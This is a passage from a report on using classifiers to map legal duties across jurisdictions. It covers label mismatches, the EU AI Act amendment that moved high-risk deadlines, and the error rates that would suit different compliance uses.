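None of these remedies fixes a definition shift by itself. Prevalence corrections and new thresholds keep each label's old meaning, and role types combine different legal definitions. Labels from the target jurisdiction come closest because local lawyers apply local definitions.

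Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, tested this kind of problem in medicine. They trained a classifier on six tumour types and applied it to patients whose doctors used a standard with only five. Accuracy was 73.8%. Removing the sixth type from the possible answers raised it to 79.7%, and also correcting for prevalence raised it to 80.7%. When the researchers left the sixth type in, the correction method estimated that 7.5% of the patients had it, even though their doctors' standard didn't include it. The researchers conclude that the list of permitted labels has to come from documentation, because it can't be inferred from the predictions.

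In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the most damaging mismatch occurred when one standard merged one type into a neighbouring type. Something similar happens when EU training data label every duty to make an effort as "obligation". No correction to the prevalence of obligations would separate these duties from other obligations.

A few hundred Korean labels could train the model to distinguish duties to "make efforts" from other duties, because that wording appears in the sentence. But the team would also have to relabel similar EU sentences, or the same kind of duty would have two different labels in the training data. The wording often doesn't show whether a duty is binding, so the team has to supply the document's legal status as a separate input.

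### An amendment that moved the dates

A correct map can become wrong even if the sentences that state the duties don't change. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. The table compares it with the original Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*.

| Rule | Date in the original text | Date in the amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
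| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of synthetic content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on certain AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | No such rule | 2 December 2026 |

In December 2026, a system using the unamended text of the EU AI Act would show that high-risk duties for a company selling hiring software began four months earlier, when they are actually a year away. It would also miss a ban that took effect that month. Adding a fixed delay to every date wouldn't help. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the general application date of 2 August 2026 still stands, except for provisions with their own dates, and the National Law Review warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause.

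Article 16 doesn't cite Article 113, which sets the dates, so a system that rechecks a duty only after a change to the duty's own article or one it cites would miss the new date. ComplianceNLP stores links between provisions and updates them every night, but in a check of 150 provisions it found only about 87% of the cross-references. Most of the ones it missed had no explicit citation.

A drop in a classifier's confidence is a useful warning for some amendments. When a Basel III amendment introduced an unfamiliar structure of nested conditions, ComplianceNLP's average confidence dropped from 0.84 to 0.62, and its monitoring raised an alert within six hours. Changing only the date in a familiar sentence probably wouldn't lower confidence this way.

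The Omnibus made other changes that a deontic label would miss. It replaced the duty in Article 4 to make efforts on AI literacy with a weaker duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", which does not require guaranteeing any particular level. Both versions contain "shall", so a classifier would probably label both as obligations.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of "safety component", which partly determines whether a system is high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, though a component whose failure endangers people or property still counts as a safety component. Some companies may therefore no longer have high-risk duties, even though the wording of the provisions imposing those duties has not changed.

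Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in machinery will move to the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission has to add corresponding requirements to that regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. A tracker that had matched a foreign rule on industrial robots to the AI Act's risk-management duty would need to replace that duty with the corresponding requirement in the Machinery Regulation.

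Feeding the amendment itself to a classifier is risky too, because a model like Brandsma and colleagues' has learned to ignore sentences that replace one article with another. It's safer to run the classifier on a consolidated text and compare the results with those for the previous version. For each field in the map, the team should record the provision and version that supplied it, so that a change to Article 113 triggers a check of every date that depends on it.

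### Uses that the error rates would permit

No published standard sets how accurate a classifier must be for each legal use. The limits below are reasonable starting points, and a company could adjust them based on how serious a mistake would be.

| Use | Error rates that would permit it | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a reading list | Duties usually rank above other text | Reads everything |
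| Choosing passages for a lawyer | Recall of at least 95%; precision can be as low as 30% | Reads flagged text and samples the rest |
| Suggesting foreign counterparts | Few missed counterparts; false matches are tolerable | Compares the definitions |
| Filling in a table of duties | At least 95% accuracy in every field | Checks each entry against the current law |
| Advising a firm that it has no duty | Misses below 1%, and a complete collection of laws | Makes the decision |

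The classifier with recall of 0.87 would be useful for sorting. At 5% prevalence, a lawyer who started with its 155 flagged provisions would find 87 of the 100 duties, compared with about eight in 155 provisions chosen at random. The lawyer would find the other 13 later, in the remaining provisions. But a lawyer who read only the flagged provisions would miss those 13, so this classifier isn't good enough to choose which passages get read unless a lower threshold raises its recall.

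Human checking is also less dependable than the last column suggests. In ComplianceNLP's first two weeks at the bank, 34% of analysts accepted its output without verifying it. That fell to 12% by the third month, after analysts practiced finding errors the team had planted. While people still reviewed every result, the system also cost 7% more per month than the manual process, even though it cut the time per update from 47 minutes to 15.

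Telling a firm that it has no duty is the most dangerous use because an empty result gives the lawyer nothing to check. Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms each have exactly one duty, and lawyers remove all the false alarms. With recall of 87%, the classifier misses the duty for 39 of those 300 firms. Together with the 700 firms that have no duty, 739 would be told they have none, and this would be false for about one in 19 of them. ComplianceNLP's estimated recall was higher, at 96%, but three of the 47 gaps it missed were critical.

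To show with 95% confidence that a classifier misses fewer than about 1% of duties, a team would need to test it on roughly 300 true duties with no misses. If 10% of provisions contain duties, the team would have to label about 3,000 provisions to find that many. Even if the classifier finds them all, a lawyer still has to search for laws outside the collection before telling the firm that it has no duty.
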